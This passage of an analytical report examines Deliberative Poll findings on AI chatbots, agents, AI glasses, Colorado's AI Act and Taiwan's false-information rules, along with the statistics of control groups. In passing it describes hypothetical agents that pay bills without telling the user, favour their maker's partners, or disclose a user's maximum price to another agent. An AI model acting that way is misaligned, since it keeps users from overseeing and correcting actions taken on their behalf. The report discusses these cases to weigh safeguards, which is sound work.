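| prepare | The agent reads the bill, fills in the payment and asks for approval. | Before the money leaves the account |
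| pay and report | The agent pays and sends the user a receipt. | Afterward, by asking for a refund |
| pay silently | The agent pays and tells nobody. | When the user checks the bank statement |

The 2025 findings suggest that many participants would accept an agent that prepares the payment. The 2024 findings suggest that people would be wary of an agent that pays without telling them. Participants in that forum were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if this was not transparent, and in India support for such autonomy fell during the deliberations. In Nigeria, 92 percent agreed that "having AI agents complete tasks autonomously will save users' time", but someone can believe this and still not want an agent to pay bills on its own.

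The findings are least clear about an agent that makes a payment and then reports it to the user. Such an agent is transparent, which was the main demand in 2024, but it acts before the user has agreed, and by 2025 the safeguard the organizers singled out was approval in advance. This is probably the most important case for a company, since an agent that has to wait for approval saves the user much less trouble.

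The size of a payment should matter too. Most people would probably worry more about a mistaken payment of $340 than one of $9, although both are financial. The medical category is just as broad, covering everything from booking a checkup to changing a dose. If a company applied the findings by category, its agent would ask for approval of trivial payments but could delete a user's family photos without asking, because that is neither medical nor financial.

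Approval protects the user only if the request contains the right information. If the agent asks "Pay the electricity bill?", the user may well agree without checking the amount. If the bill is forged and the amount is plausible, the user needs to see that the payee's bank account has changed since last month.

### From notice to approval

The three forums on chatbots and agents all found more support when a safeguard was in place, but the safeguards they highlighted were different:

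| Forum | What the system would do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Use past conversations | The user knows about it |
| 2024, agents | Remember past behavior and preferences | The user chooses the settings and can change them |
| 2025, agents (industry-wide) | Carry out medical and financial tasks | The user approves the final action |

The forums can't confirm that people demand more control over AI agents than over chatbots because agents act and chatbots only talk. The organizers chose the safeguards in each forum, participants in 2023 rated few proposals that offered more than a notice, and the countries changed each time. The explanation is still plausible. A user who sees a notice about a chatbot's memory can stop talking to it, but a notice that an agent has sent $340 to the wrong account comes too late to prevent the mistake.

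The results on memory come closest to a direct comparison. In 2023, only 25 to 38 percent of participants in each country accepted a chatbot's use of past conversations if the user didn't know. A year later, 58 percent of South Africans and 83 percent of Nigerians accepted memory by default. The difference in wording could account for most of the gap. The 2023 proposal explicitly said that the user was not informed, while a default is a setting that the user may know about and be able to change. The higher numbers therefore don't necessarily mean that people had become less protective of their data, or that these countries care less about it.

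Approval before an action is also more obviously inconvenient than a notice, because the user has to be there to give it. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, lists convenience and speed among the values that compete with oversight. If the 2025 proposals mentioned this inconvenience, support for approval in advance is stronger evidence that people value oversight than the 2023 support for notices, which require almost no effort from users. The organizers' summaries don't make clear whether the proposals mentioned it. The project's own survey on agents, conducted alongside the forum, is also relevant to this tradeoff.

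### Approval when agents work for hours

Agents now often work for hours on a single task, so if participants meant that a user should approve every step, their advice would already be impractical for many uses. An agent organizing a family's move to another city might take 300 actions, such as opening a website, comparing two removal firms or drafting a letter. Approving them all at half a minute each would take two and a half hours, and few people would still be reading the requests carefully by the end.

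The lab's summary, though, refers to approval "before finalizing an action". An agent could do nearly all of the work for the move without asking and stop only before it pays a deposit, signs a lease or cancels a contract. If ten of the 300 actions needed approval, approving them would take five minutes. This seems practical even for long tasks, though the work may stall if the agent needs an answer while the user is asleep.

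Asking for the user's approval only at the last step leaves a gap that grows with the length of the task, because much of the possible harm comes earlier. To get a quote or apply for an apartment, the agent may send the family's bank statements to several landlords, and the family can't undo that by refusing to sign the lease. The lab mentions safeguards for privacy *or* user control, but a long-running agent probably needs both.

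Users could also give standing permission, for example to pay any known company up to $100. The 2024 results on memory offer some indirect support for this, because participants preferred settings they could update over a single question at the start. But permission to remember a preference is a much smaller matter than permission to spend money. A future forum could ask participants to compare a spending limit with approval of each payment, and tell them how many interruptions would be likely under each rule.

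People would probably not choose the most frequent interruptions, because support for a chatbot notice with every answer fell in all four countries in 2023.

### Questions without a reported answer

Neither organizer reports a finding on who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake. In the electricity bill example, it could be the user, the maker of the agent, the payment company or the electricity company. Approval in advance makes this question more pressing, because a company could argue that a user who approved a payment is responsible for it. Some participants might have been less enthusiastic about approving each payment if they had known it would also make them liable.

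The summaries also don't mention conflicts of interest. An agent from a delivery company may favor restaurants that pay the company more, and an agent from a payment company may favor its own payment service. The user can approve every order without learning that a cheaper one was available.

Agents also increasingly deal with one another. If a user's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, it may reveal the highest price the user would pay before the user is asked for "final approval". Participants wanted to know when they are dealing with an agent, but that preference does not address what two agents should be allowed to tell each other.

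The lab describes the preference for low-risk tasks as participants' "current" view and places it in an "early phase" of agents' development. People may well hand over more to agents as they get used to them, but experience with serious mistakes could just as easily make them more cautious. A single forum can't show which way opinion is moving.

### The 2026 forum

Siu said that the 2026 industry-wide forum would cover a wider range of issues, but the lab did not name the additional companies or the countries in its announcement.

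The forum does not seem to have taken place by the middle of the year. Meta's page listed no 2026 forum when it was updated on June 5. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for a July 27 symposium, lists only the 2025 industry-wide forum. The symposium, on trust in AI and obstacles to its adoption, was open only to invited industry leaders and experts, so it was not a substitute for a forum with a sample of the public.

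An undated seminar notice from Stanford FSI refers to a "recently completed" 2026 industry-wide forum. But it lists the same six companies and links to the results from November 2025, so the year is probably a mistake.

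## Survey results on who should make the rules

The chatbot and agent forums were mostly about how a product should behave. In the November 2025 forum on AI wearables, Meta also asked who should decide the rules. Two other Deliberative Polls dealt with what the law should require. Taiwan's digital ministry held one on false information in 2024, and Stanford's lab held one in 2025 on a Colorado law about automated decisions. Neither Meta nor any government had to follow the advice from these three forums.

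### What AI glasses may record

By the end of the forum, 72.7 percent of Americans opposed always-on glasses, which record without being told to. Participants rated these glasses and the two alternatives that give the wearer more control, both for the present and for an imagined future, ten years away, in which people commonly wear AI glasses. The table gives the percentage in favor before and after the forum:

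| AI glasses should... | US, now | India, now | US, in ten years | India, in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always process the surroundings and record on their own | 18 → 16 | 53 → 39 | 22 → 16 | 54 → 42 |
| choose what to record but ask the wearer first | 41 → 46 | 70 → 76 | 47 → 41 | 73 → 75 |
| process and record only when the wearer directs it | 73 → 86 | 81 → 81 | 74 → 83 | 79 → 79 |

Glasses controlled by the wearer were the most popular design in both countries. The countries differed more on glasses that ask before recording, which about three-quarters of Indians and fewer than half of Americans accepted. Answers changed little when participants were asked about ten years from now. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, many participants expected the technology to handle autonomous recording better by then, but 71 percent of Americans still opposed autonomous recording.

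All three proposals were about the wearer's control of the glasses, and none gave bystanders a say. Even the most popular design would let someone secretly film a stranger on a train, because the wearer would be in full control. Rules would have to settle whether wearers may film strangers at all, and participants rated separate proposals on who should make the rules.

### Who should decide how people use AI glasses

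Participants rated each possible decision-maker separately, in public, at work or school, and in private settings such as the home. These are again the percentages in favor before and after:

| Who should decide? | US, public | US, work or school | US, private | India, public | India, work or school | India, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, based on social norms | 59 → 68 | 47 → 49 | 70 → 84 | 73 → 71 | 69 → 61 | 75 → 79 |
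| Workplaces and schools | – | 63 → 80 | – | – | 75 → 80 | – |
| Governments | 32 → 39 | 30 → 36 | 15 → 15 | 65 → 74 | 66 → 71 | 53 → 47 |
| Companies | 23 → 24 | 23 → 34 | 15 → 15 | 58 → 53 | 49 → 56 | 46 → 42 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 22 → 20 | 16 → 19 | 16 → 16 | 62 → 50 | 52 → 49 | 47 → 42 |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 36 → 24 | 27 → 17 | 47 → 45 | 42 → 37 | 46 → 37 | 52 → 47 |

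The two countries agreed most clearly about work and school. After deliberating, 80.4 percent of American participants and 79.6 percent of Indian participants wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules on their own premises. Participants mentioned cheating by students, and privacy and data security at work. They may also have found the question easy because employers and schools already make rules about phones.

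For public places, 67.9 percent of Americans wanted people to decide for themselves and 38.9 percent wanted government to decide. Some doubted the government's motives and competence, or thought nobody could enforce the rules. Others pointed out that society had already adapted to smartphones, which can also record strangers.

Most American participants also came to oppose having no rules in public. Opposition rose from 47.9 to 64.5 percent, and support fell from 35.8 to 24.3 percent. At least 32 percent must therefore have wanted people to decide for themselves and also opposed having no rules. They may have counted social norms as rules, since the proposal on individual choice mentioned such norms. Or they may have wanted the law to punish misuse and leave everything else to the wearer. Some participants said that people who misuse their glasses should be held responsible.

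The proposals did not allow for that second view. A person can support a ban on filming in changing rooms without thinking that "governments should decide how people can use AI glasses", which sounds like control over every use. The 38.9 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many Americans would support a particular law.

Americans became more convinced that public places need rules, but hardly more willing to let any institution write them. The average rating for having no rules fell from 4.2 to 3.2, while the averages for governments and companies moved by 0.2 points or less, which could be due to chance. The lab surveyed a control group before and after the event but published only the group's ratings from before it, so it isn't clear how much of these changes came from deliberating.

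Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement both report that Americans favored "individual agency" in public settings. Neither mentions the opposition to having no rules, or that only 23.9 percent of Americans wanted companies to decide. Without the first result, readers could mistake support for "individual agency" for a wish to be left alone. The second matters because Meta makes smart glasses.

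The meaning of "companies" is less clear in the workplace results, where American support for letting companies decide rose by 11 points, to 34.1 percent. The proposal probably referred to the companies that make the glasses, since workplaces had their own proposal, but an office worker could easily have taken it to mean the employer.

### How different are India and the United States?

In India, 74.1 percent of participants wanted government to make the rules for public places, nearly twice the American figure. Some of this gap is probably because Indian participants were more inclined to agree with proposals in general. Their support was higher for 14 of the 16 combinations of decision-maker and setting, including proposals that contradict each other. For public places, the percentages add up to an average of 2.9 of the five proposals supported per Indian participant, compared with 1.7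 per American.

Comparing the order of the answers within each country avoids this problem. Government came first in India and second in the United States, where it ranked ahead of companies, the AI assistant and no rules. The main difference is that Americans favored individual choice over government by 29 points, while Indians were about evenly divided between the two.

The lab describes Indian participants' preference for government as slight, which is fair because support for letting people decide for themselves was 71.4 percent, less than 3 points lower. At least 45 percent of participants supported both. Before the forum, individual choice was 8 points ahead. One participant explained the case for government by calling it the "strongest authority" on public affairs.

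Indian participants also distinguished more between public and private settings after deliberating. Their support for government making the rules rose by 9 points for public settings and fell by 6 for private ones. The gap grew from 12 to 27 points, which a general habit of agreeing can't explain.

In India, support for leaving decisions to the AI assistant in public places fell by 12 points, but 50.0 percent of participants were still in favor and 39.9 percent were opposed, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's table. That is not a rejection, although the lab's report on India concludes that participants "rejected" leaving decisions to the assistant. In discussion, many Indians described an assistant that uses maps to work out whether the wearer may record in a place such as a government building. That assistant would apply someone else's rule, but under the proposal the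 assistant would decide for itself. Some participants may have pictured an assistant that applies existing rules when they rated the proposal, which could explain part of the support.

Few participants lived in rural India, so these figures are weak evidence of views there. In the American sample, education may have affected people's views. After deliberating, Americans with different levels of education gave significantly different ratings to seven proposals, four of them about letting companies decide. People who had finished high school but gone no further were the most favorable to companies, and people who hadn't finished high school were the least. But only about 14 people in the sample hadn't finished high school, and no two groups differed significantly when the lab compared them directly.

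### The Colorado AI Act

When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened its deliberation on the Colorado AI Act in October 2025, the federal government had passed no general law on AI, and most states had bills of their own. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

The Act, which Colorado's legislature passed in 2024, is mainly about automated decisions, not chatbots. It covers "predictive" systems, such as software that scores rental applications to help landlords choose tenants. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a data protection think tank, chatbots that give people information were exempt from the Act's main duties if their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content. Companies still had to tell consumers when they were dealing with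 an AI system, including a chatbot.

Participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal responsibilities of two groups of companies. "Developers" make a system and "deployers" use it, so in the apartment example the landlord is the deployer. The law's main duties were as follows:

| Who | Duty or right under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Deployers | Take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by the system. The law presumed that they had done so if they met set conditions, such as running a risk management program and assessing the system's impact. |
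| Developers | Tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system has probably caused discrimination. |
| People affected | Receive notice that a system is in use, learn the reasons for an adverse decision, correct wrong data and appeal to a human. |

The Colorado General Assembly's (2024) summary of the bill describes the companies' duties, and a policy brief by the Future of Privacy Forum describes the rights of the people affected. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected tenant could not have sued under it.

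The lab reports that it compared participants with the control groups, but its account of the event contains no ratings, so readers can't tell from it which duties participants supported or whether Coloradans differed from other Americans. The Colorado sample had only 52 people, so it could have revealed only very large differences. Its margin of error is nearly 14 points, and the state and national samples would need to differ by more than about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

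The records of the event are also inconsistent. Gelauff and colleagues, who run the platform, date it to September and count 186 people in the discussion rooms, although at least as many people should have been placed in rooms as took part. The average person spent about two hours there, which is not long for discussing a statute with this many parts.

Other surveys suggest that people initially support such duties. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, part of a civil rights coalition that campaigns for protections against biased AI, found in a national poll that 75 percent of adults wanted companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll can't show how many would still agree after hearing what this would cost a small landlord, but a deliberation on the Act could.

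Participants in an earlier Deliberative Poll became more supportive of using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work program and grant parole after deliberating, according to a study listed by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. They were judging its use by public authorities, however, and might have felt differently about a landlord using it.

### What became of the Act

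The Act was not in force when participants discussed it. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but the legislature had postponed it to June 30, as Government Technology reports. In March 2026 a committee formed by Governor Jared Polis proposed changes. The Colorado Sun (2026) attributed the delays to disagreement over how to balance consumer protection with innovation and workability.

The legislature then replaced much of the Act with a narrower law, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the new law drops the special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws. Deployers no longer have to adopt a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment. The law also exempts low-stakes and routine decisions, advertising and several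 other uses.

As of July 2026, companies had never had to comply with the duties that participants discussed, because Colorado suspended enforcement of the original Act before narrowing it. Participants' views on those duties no longer concern Colorado's current law, but they could still be useful to other states considering similar bills.

The change also shows why a proposal's details matter. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), the governor's committee, drafted a definition of "adverse outcome" that covered both refusals and much worse prices or terms. Under that draft, a tenant who got the apartment but at a much higher rent because of a computer's score could have claimed the law's protections. Someone who supports "consumer rights" in general may not have thought about that case.

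### Taiwan's Deliberative Poll on false information

On March 23, 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held a Deliberative Poll with Stanford and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that 447 people took part. They discussed what large online platforms and the government should do about deepfakes and other false information.

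The organizers sent text messages from a government number to 200,000 randomly chosen people and received 1,760 valid responses, a rate below 1 percent. They selected a sample from these respondents by gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. About 88 percent of participants had a college degree, and the organizers did not weight for education.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, reports very high support for almost every proposal:

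| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate standards until they pass review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
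| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

At least 71 percent of participants must have given "primary" responsibility to both the platforms and the government. They most likely wanted both to do more. The ratings can't settle the first question on the agenda, whether self-regulation or government supervision is preferable.

Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points, far more than for any other proposal. Support for most of the others fell by a few points. The ministry doesn't explain the larger fall. Participants may have heard that disclosure would help people who spread false information avoid detection, or that it would expose trade secrets. The ministry reports no control group.

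Participants accepted a strong role for government but had doubts about how it would use its power. They asked the experts how officials could judge the truth of content without suppressing free speech, and how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies. The ministry was not neutral, because it had recently opened a center to evaluate AI systems and one proposal was to add information integrity to the center's criteria. That proposal won 87.9 percent support.

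In April 2024 the ministry discussed the results with large international technology companies, which it says were willing to submit their language models to the center. It also links the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would require online advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. The draft is in line with what participants wanted, but the ministry doesn't identify any change to it that they prompted.

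### Product settings and public authority

When users disagree about how a chatbot should behave, a company can often let each of them choose. For example, if three-quarters of users want a chatbot to remember past conversations and the rest do not, the company can make memory a setting. This does not work for recording in public, because a passenger who films a train carriage also films everyone else in view. Either the wearer of the recording device or somebody else has to prevail, so the size and makeup of the minority matter more. A forum that samples the whole population at least includes future bystanders as well as future wearers, although the proposals on recording addressed all participants as wearers.

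The forums also differed in whom the rules would restrict. In the forum on glasses, government would limit what individuals may do with something they own, while in Taiwan and Colorado it would restrict companies. This probably explains part of the gap between the 38.9 percent of Americans who wanted government to decide about glasses in public and the 86.2 percent of Taiwanese participants who gave it primary responsibility for information integrity. Americans don't seem to oppose government rules for AI as such. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a July 2025 survey that found overwhelming support for federal regulation of AI among both Republicans and Democrats.

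The gap can't measure how much the two publics trust their governments. The subjects, wording and samples all differed, and nearly every proposal in Taiwan was popular. Trust can also change with the government in office, which is probably not true of an objection to secret recording.

The comparison between India and the United States is sounder because both groups rated the same proposals in the same month. But the proposals didn't specify which government would decide. Two Americans with similar views may have rated government quite differently if one pictured Congress and the other pictured the city council.

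## What control groups and experiments show about the effect of deliberating

During the 2023 forum, American participants' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on a scale of 0 to 10. Support also fell from 5.14 to 4.77 in the American control group, which did not deliberate, so some of the participants' change would probably have happened without the forum.

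### Difference in differences

Researchers estimate the effect of deliberating by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. For the American figures, this difference in differences is

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Chang and colleagues get −0.595, presumably from unrounded averages. On this estimate, deliberating explains a little over 60 percent of the fall. The same proposal gives different results in the other countries:

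| Use past conversations, even without informing the user | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.08 → 4.02 | 4.14 → 3.23 | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.11 → 4.15 |
| Control group | 5.75 → 5.85 | 4.43 → 3.98 | 5.07 → 4.85 | 5.14 → 4.77 |
| Difference in differences | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |

The effect is statistically significant everywhere except Germany. German participants' views changed nearly as much as the Americans' did, but the views of German controls, who did not deliberate, changed half as much, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The controls' views may have changed because the first survey made some of them think about the subject, or because chatbots were in the news.

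The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. They don't have to start from the same average rating, but the estimate is easier to trust when they do, and in Germany they often didn't. For example, the average rating for relying mainly on the user's national organizations rose from 5.32 to 5.80 among German participants and fell from 6.02 to 5.49 among the controls. The estimated effect is 1.01, the largest in Germany, but more than half of that comes from the fall among the controls, who did not deliberate, and the participants' average ended only 0.31 points above the controls'. If the controls' first average was high by chance and the participants' was low, the two averages would have moved closer together even without the forum.

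In another German result, participants became slightly less favorable to secret AI help with human relationships (3.16 to 3.04), while the controls became much less favorable (3.88 to 3.31). Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' change gives a significant positive effect of 0.45. This seems more likely to reflect the controls' unusually high starting point than deliberation making Germans more tolerant of secret help.

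### Thirty results out of 144

Chang and colleagues compared changes in participants' ratings with changes in the control group's on 36 questions in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. Participants' ratings changed significantly in roughly 50 of these. A little under half of those changes remained significant after subtracting the control group's change. Including a few cases in which mainly the control group's ratings changed, there were 30 significant effects: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States.

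Some of the 30 are probably false alarms. A test at the usual 5 percent threshold will find an effect that isn't there one time in twenty, so 144 tests would produce about seven significant results even if the forum had changed nobody's mind. Stricter thresholds let fewer through:

| Threshold | Significant results expected by chance | Significant results found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 | 30 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 10 |
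| 0.1% | 0.1 | 4 |

The forum clearly had some effect, since chance would very rarely produce 30 significant results. But up to about a quarter of them could be false positives, and the 5 percent test can't identify which. The four strongest would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests. They are the Brazilian fall in the table above, the German rise on national organizations, and two Spanish rises in support for using past conversations when the user is informed.

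The American results are weak as a set. If the questions were unrelated, chance alone would produce four or more significant results out of 36 about one time in ten. Some of the American effects are more credible because they also appear in other countries. In all four countries, deliberating lowered ratings for using past conversations without informing the user, and raised ratings for using them if the user is informed and can see and delete the history. Both effects are significant in three of the four countries, which makes this the best-supported finding about how the 2023 forum changed opinion.

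The evidence from control groups is weaker for other shifts. Deliberating significantly raised ratings for romance with chatbots by informed users only in Germany, where participants had started more than a point below the controls. The comparison omits the forum's biggest shift, a 16-point rise in Spaniards' preference for human-like chatbots, because the general question on human-likeness is not among the 36. Deliberating did have a significant effect in Spain on a related proposal, to make chatbots as human-like as possible if the user is informed.

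### The volunteers who didn't turn up

The controls in 2023 had also volunteered for the forum, which makes them a much better comparison than the general public. People who volunteer to discuss AI may follow the subject more closely than others and so change their views faster, even without a forum.

Low attendance partly undoes this advantage. Only 39 percent of the people invited took part, while the control group also includes people who would not have attended. Ideally, participants would be compared only with the controls who would have attended, but nobody knows who they are. If people willing to spend a weekend discussing AI were already reading about it that autumn, some of their change would have happened without the forum.

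Medical researchers face the same problem when patients don't take their pills. They usually compare everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not the patients complied, and call this an "intention-to-treat" analysis. The no-shows dilute the effect. If the forum lowered American attendees' ratings by 0.60 and had no effect on the other invitees, the average effect on everyone invited would be

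0.406 × (−0.60) = −0.24

because 40.6 percent of invited Americans took part. Dividing by the attendance rate then recovers the effect on those who came. Nobody can do this for 2023, because YouGov sent the second survey only to attendees and controls. Sending it to the roughly 2,400 others as well would have been a cheap way to strengthen the results.

For the American half of the 2025 forum on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published only the controls' first ratings, so their changes can't be compared with the participants'. The 2023 control groups offer a rough substitute. None of their average ratings moved by more than 0.58 points on any of the 36 questions. In 2025, American participants' ratings fell by 0.76 for always-on glasses and by 1.04 for having no rules in public, and rose by 1.30 for letting workplaces and schools decide. Deliberating is the most likely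 cause of changes that large. The 0.2-point rise for government rules in public is well within the range of the controls' changes, so it can't be credited to deliberating with the same confidence. The comparison is only approximate, since answers about an unfamiliar product may be less stable than answers about chatbots.

### What participants learned

Participants in 2023 answered five factual questions before and after the forum. All the answers were in the briefing materials. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly:

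| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot "hallucination" is | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |
| Average of all five questions | 29.9 → 33.6 | 36.4 → 47.8 | 35.1 → 44.6 | 40.7 → 50.1 |

In every country, participants gained most on the question about hallucinations. Gains on the question about training data were small in Brazil and the United States but substantial in Germany. The contrast was sharper among American participants in the forum on glasses, who gained about 17 points on hallucinations and one point on training data. The definition of a striking word is probably easier to remember than a list of data sources, and more useful in an argument about whether to trust a chatbot.

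Even after the weekend, participants got at least half of the answers wrong, or nearly half in the United States. That is little knowledge for opinion that is called "informed", although five questions can't cover everything people learned. For example, someone may forget what a model is trained on and still understand why a stranger would object to being filmed.

Chang and colleagues found that gains on questions with a single correct answer came with fewer "don't know" answers. They suggest that people were acquiring new knowledge, not necessarily replacing false beliefs. Some people may just have become more willing to guess, and a quarter of random guesses on a four-option question would be right on average. The published scores also omit the control group, though retaking a quiz without seeing the answers is unlikely to raise a score by 15 or 20 points.

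Across the four countries, more learning did not go with more opinion change. Brazilians learned the least by this measure, but once the control groups' changes are subtracted, they had seven significant changes in ratings, compared with four for Americans. They also had the largest change in any country. Four countries are too few to settle whether people change their minds in proportion to the facts they learn, but these results don't support that idea.

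### Warmer views of AI

In every forum for which the lab has published figures, participants also came to think better of AI. The lab combines three questions about whether AI has a positive impact on the participant's everyday life, work environment and personal life. The table gives the percentage who thought it did:

| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
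| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| 2025 (glasses) | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 |

The South African rise is too small to mean much, but the pattern is otherwise consistent. Arnesen, Tai and Serban point out in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is less clear how much the pattern varies between demographic groups. The two American rows show that participants in 2025 started 11.6 points less favorable than those in 2023, a bigger gap than the rise during either event.

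An organizer would say that people changed their opinions because they learned what AI can do and judged it more fairly. *Beyond Polarization* offers some support for this explanation of opinion change in general, since it links changes after deliberation to well-reasoned arguments. But the link is a correlation, and people may repeat the arguments for a view they were already starting to adopt.

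Trying a chatbot could explain the rise in favorable views equally well. In 2023, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys. In the United States it rose by 11.8 points, more than twice the rise in favorable views, so new users could account for the whole change. The lab could test this with data it already has by checking whether people who had used chatbots before the forum also became more favorable.

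Meta paid for the forums and sells the products, so the materials could have been biased in its favor. But either they were not a crude sales pitch or the pitch failed, because some opinions moved against the products. In 2023, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Among Germans, agreement rose most for a statement about privacy and data security. Participants in 2025 turned against always-on glasses, even as they became more favorable to AI in general. However, participants in all four countries in 2023 became less likely to agree that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically.

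The choice of proposals may have introduced a subtler slant, which is harder to rule out. Nearly all the proposals are about how a chatbot should behave, and hardly any address whether people should use one. Spending a weekend discussing how a technology should behave may make it seem manageable, even if every argument in the briefing is fair. Participants may also have felt some goodwill toward AI after an event they enjoyed. Giving randomly chosen groups different briefings would help separate these explanations, and so would publishing the control group's answers.

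### An experiment on AI in government

A Norwegian experiment avoids several of these problems. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Deliberative Poll on three decisions that officials might one day make with the help of AI: where refugees settle, which people on sick leave should attend a meeting about returning to work, and who gets parole. *Enhancing public sector AI*, Arnesen's policy brief on the project, reports that the comparison group also deliberated, but about capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Both groups had therefore given up their time, used Stanford's platform and answered the survey twice.

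The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale of 1 to 7. The right-hand column follows from the averages:

| Use AI to help decide... | Discussed AI (118 people) | Discussed carbon capture (89 people) | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| where refugees settle | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | 0.88 |
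| who on sick leave attends a meeting | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | 0.80 |
| who gets parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | 0.97 |

The researchers' own regressions give slightly larger effects, between 0.85 and 1.00, all highly significant. Relative to the length of the scale, these effects are bigger than any in the 2023 forum. On parole, the AI group went from leaning against to leaning in favor. The group that discussed carbon capture hardly changed its views, so neither deliberating in itself nor retaking the survey can explain much of the AI group's shift.

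The result is also relevant to the more favorable views of AI in Meta's forums. Participants in the AI group could not try out a parole algorithm at home, so support can rise without people using the product. A slanted briefing or a persuasive expert could still explain the rise, because everyone in that group had the same materials and experts.

Arnesen and colleagues emphasize that support rose after participants had acquired more knowledge. Self-rated knowledge of AI rose only in the AI group. But the experiment varied reading, discussion and expert answers together, so it can't show that knowledge changed people's minds. Being persuaded may itself make people feel better informed. The sample is also a limitation, because the researchers recruited 207 of the 24,001 residents they drew at random, and 61 percent of those who took part had higher education, against 37 percent of the full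 sample. Their weighting corrected for age, gender and county but not for education.

### Information alone against deliberation

Holding a forum costs far more than sending people a video, so it matters whether the discussion adds anything. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, a study in Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas worth about fifteen times its annual economic output. They interviewed 2,001 adults across the country about what to do with the gas and the money. They then showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video on the options. The researchers invited 401 of those 702, also chosen at random, to a two-day Deliberative Poll in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came.

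The trial handles two weaknesses of the 2023 forum much better. The researchers counted everyone they had invited as part of the deliberation group, including the 31 who did not attend, so self-selection in attendance could not bias the comparison. They also combined many survey questions into six indices and registered these publicly before the event, which left only a few main tests.

Effects are in standard deviations, compared with people in areas where nobody saw the video. An effect of 0.27 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 61st percentile:

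| | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

People learned from the video, but it did not noticeably change any of their opinions. Deliberation clearly changed three of the five opinions, and its effect on transparency was borderline. Tanzanians wanted to spend the money soon, and two days of discussion did not change that. Economists generally advise countries to save much of a windfall, so this result is a caution for organizers who hope deliberation will bring the public round to the experts' position.

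Sandefur and colleagues conclude that "deliberation per se" drove the effects, which goes somewhat beyond what their design can show. People in the deliberation group had two days, a panel of national experts and a trip to Dar es Salaam, while the others had 30 minutes of video. The deliberation group also learned more. To isolate the effect of deliberation, the trial would have needed a group that spent two days listening to the same experts without discussing anything. The trial does show that a short briefing is a poor substitute for the whole event. A company that sent users a video about AI agents and then polled them would probably get answers close to those of an ordinary poll.

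### Do small groups distort opinion?

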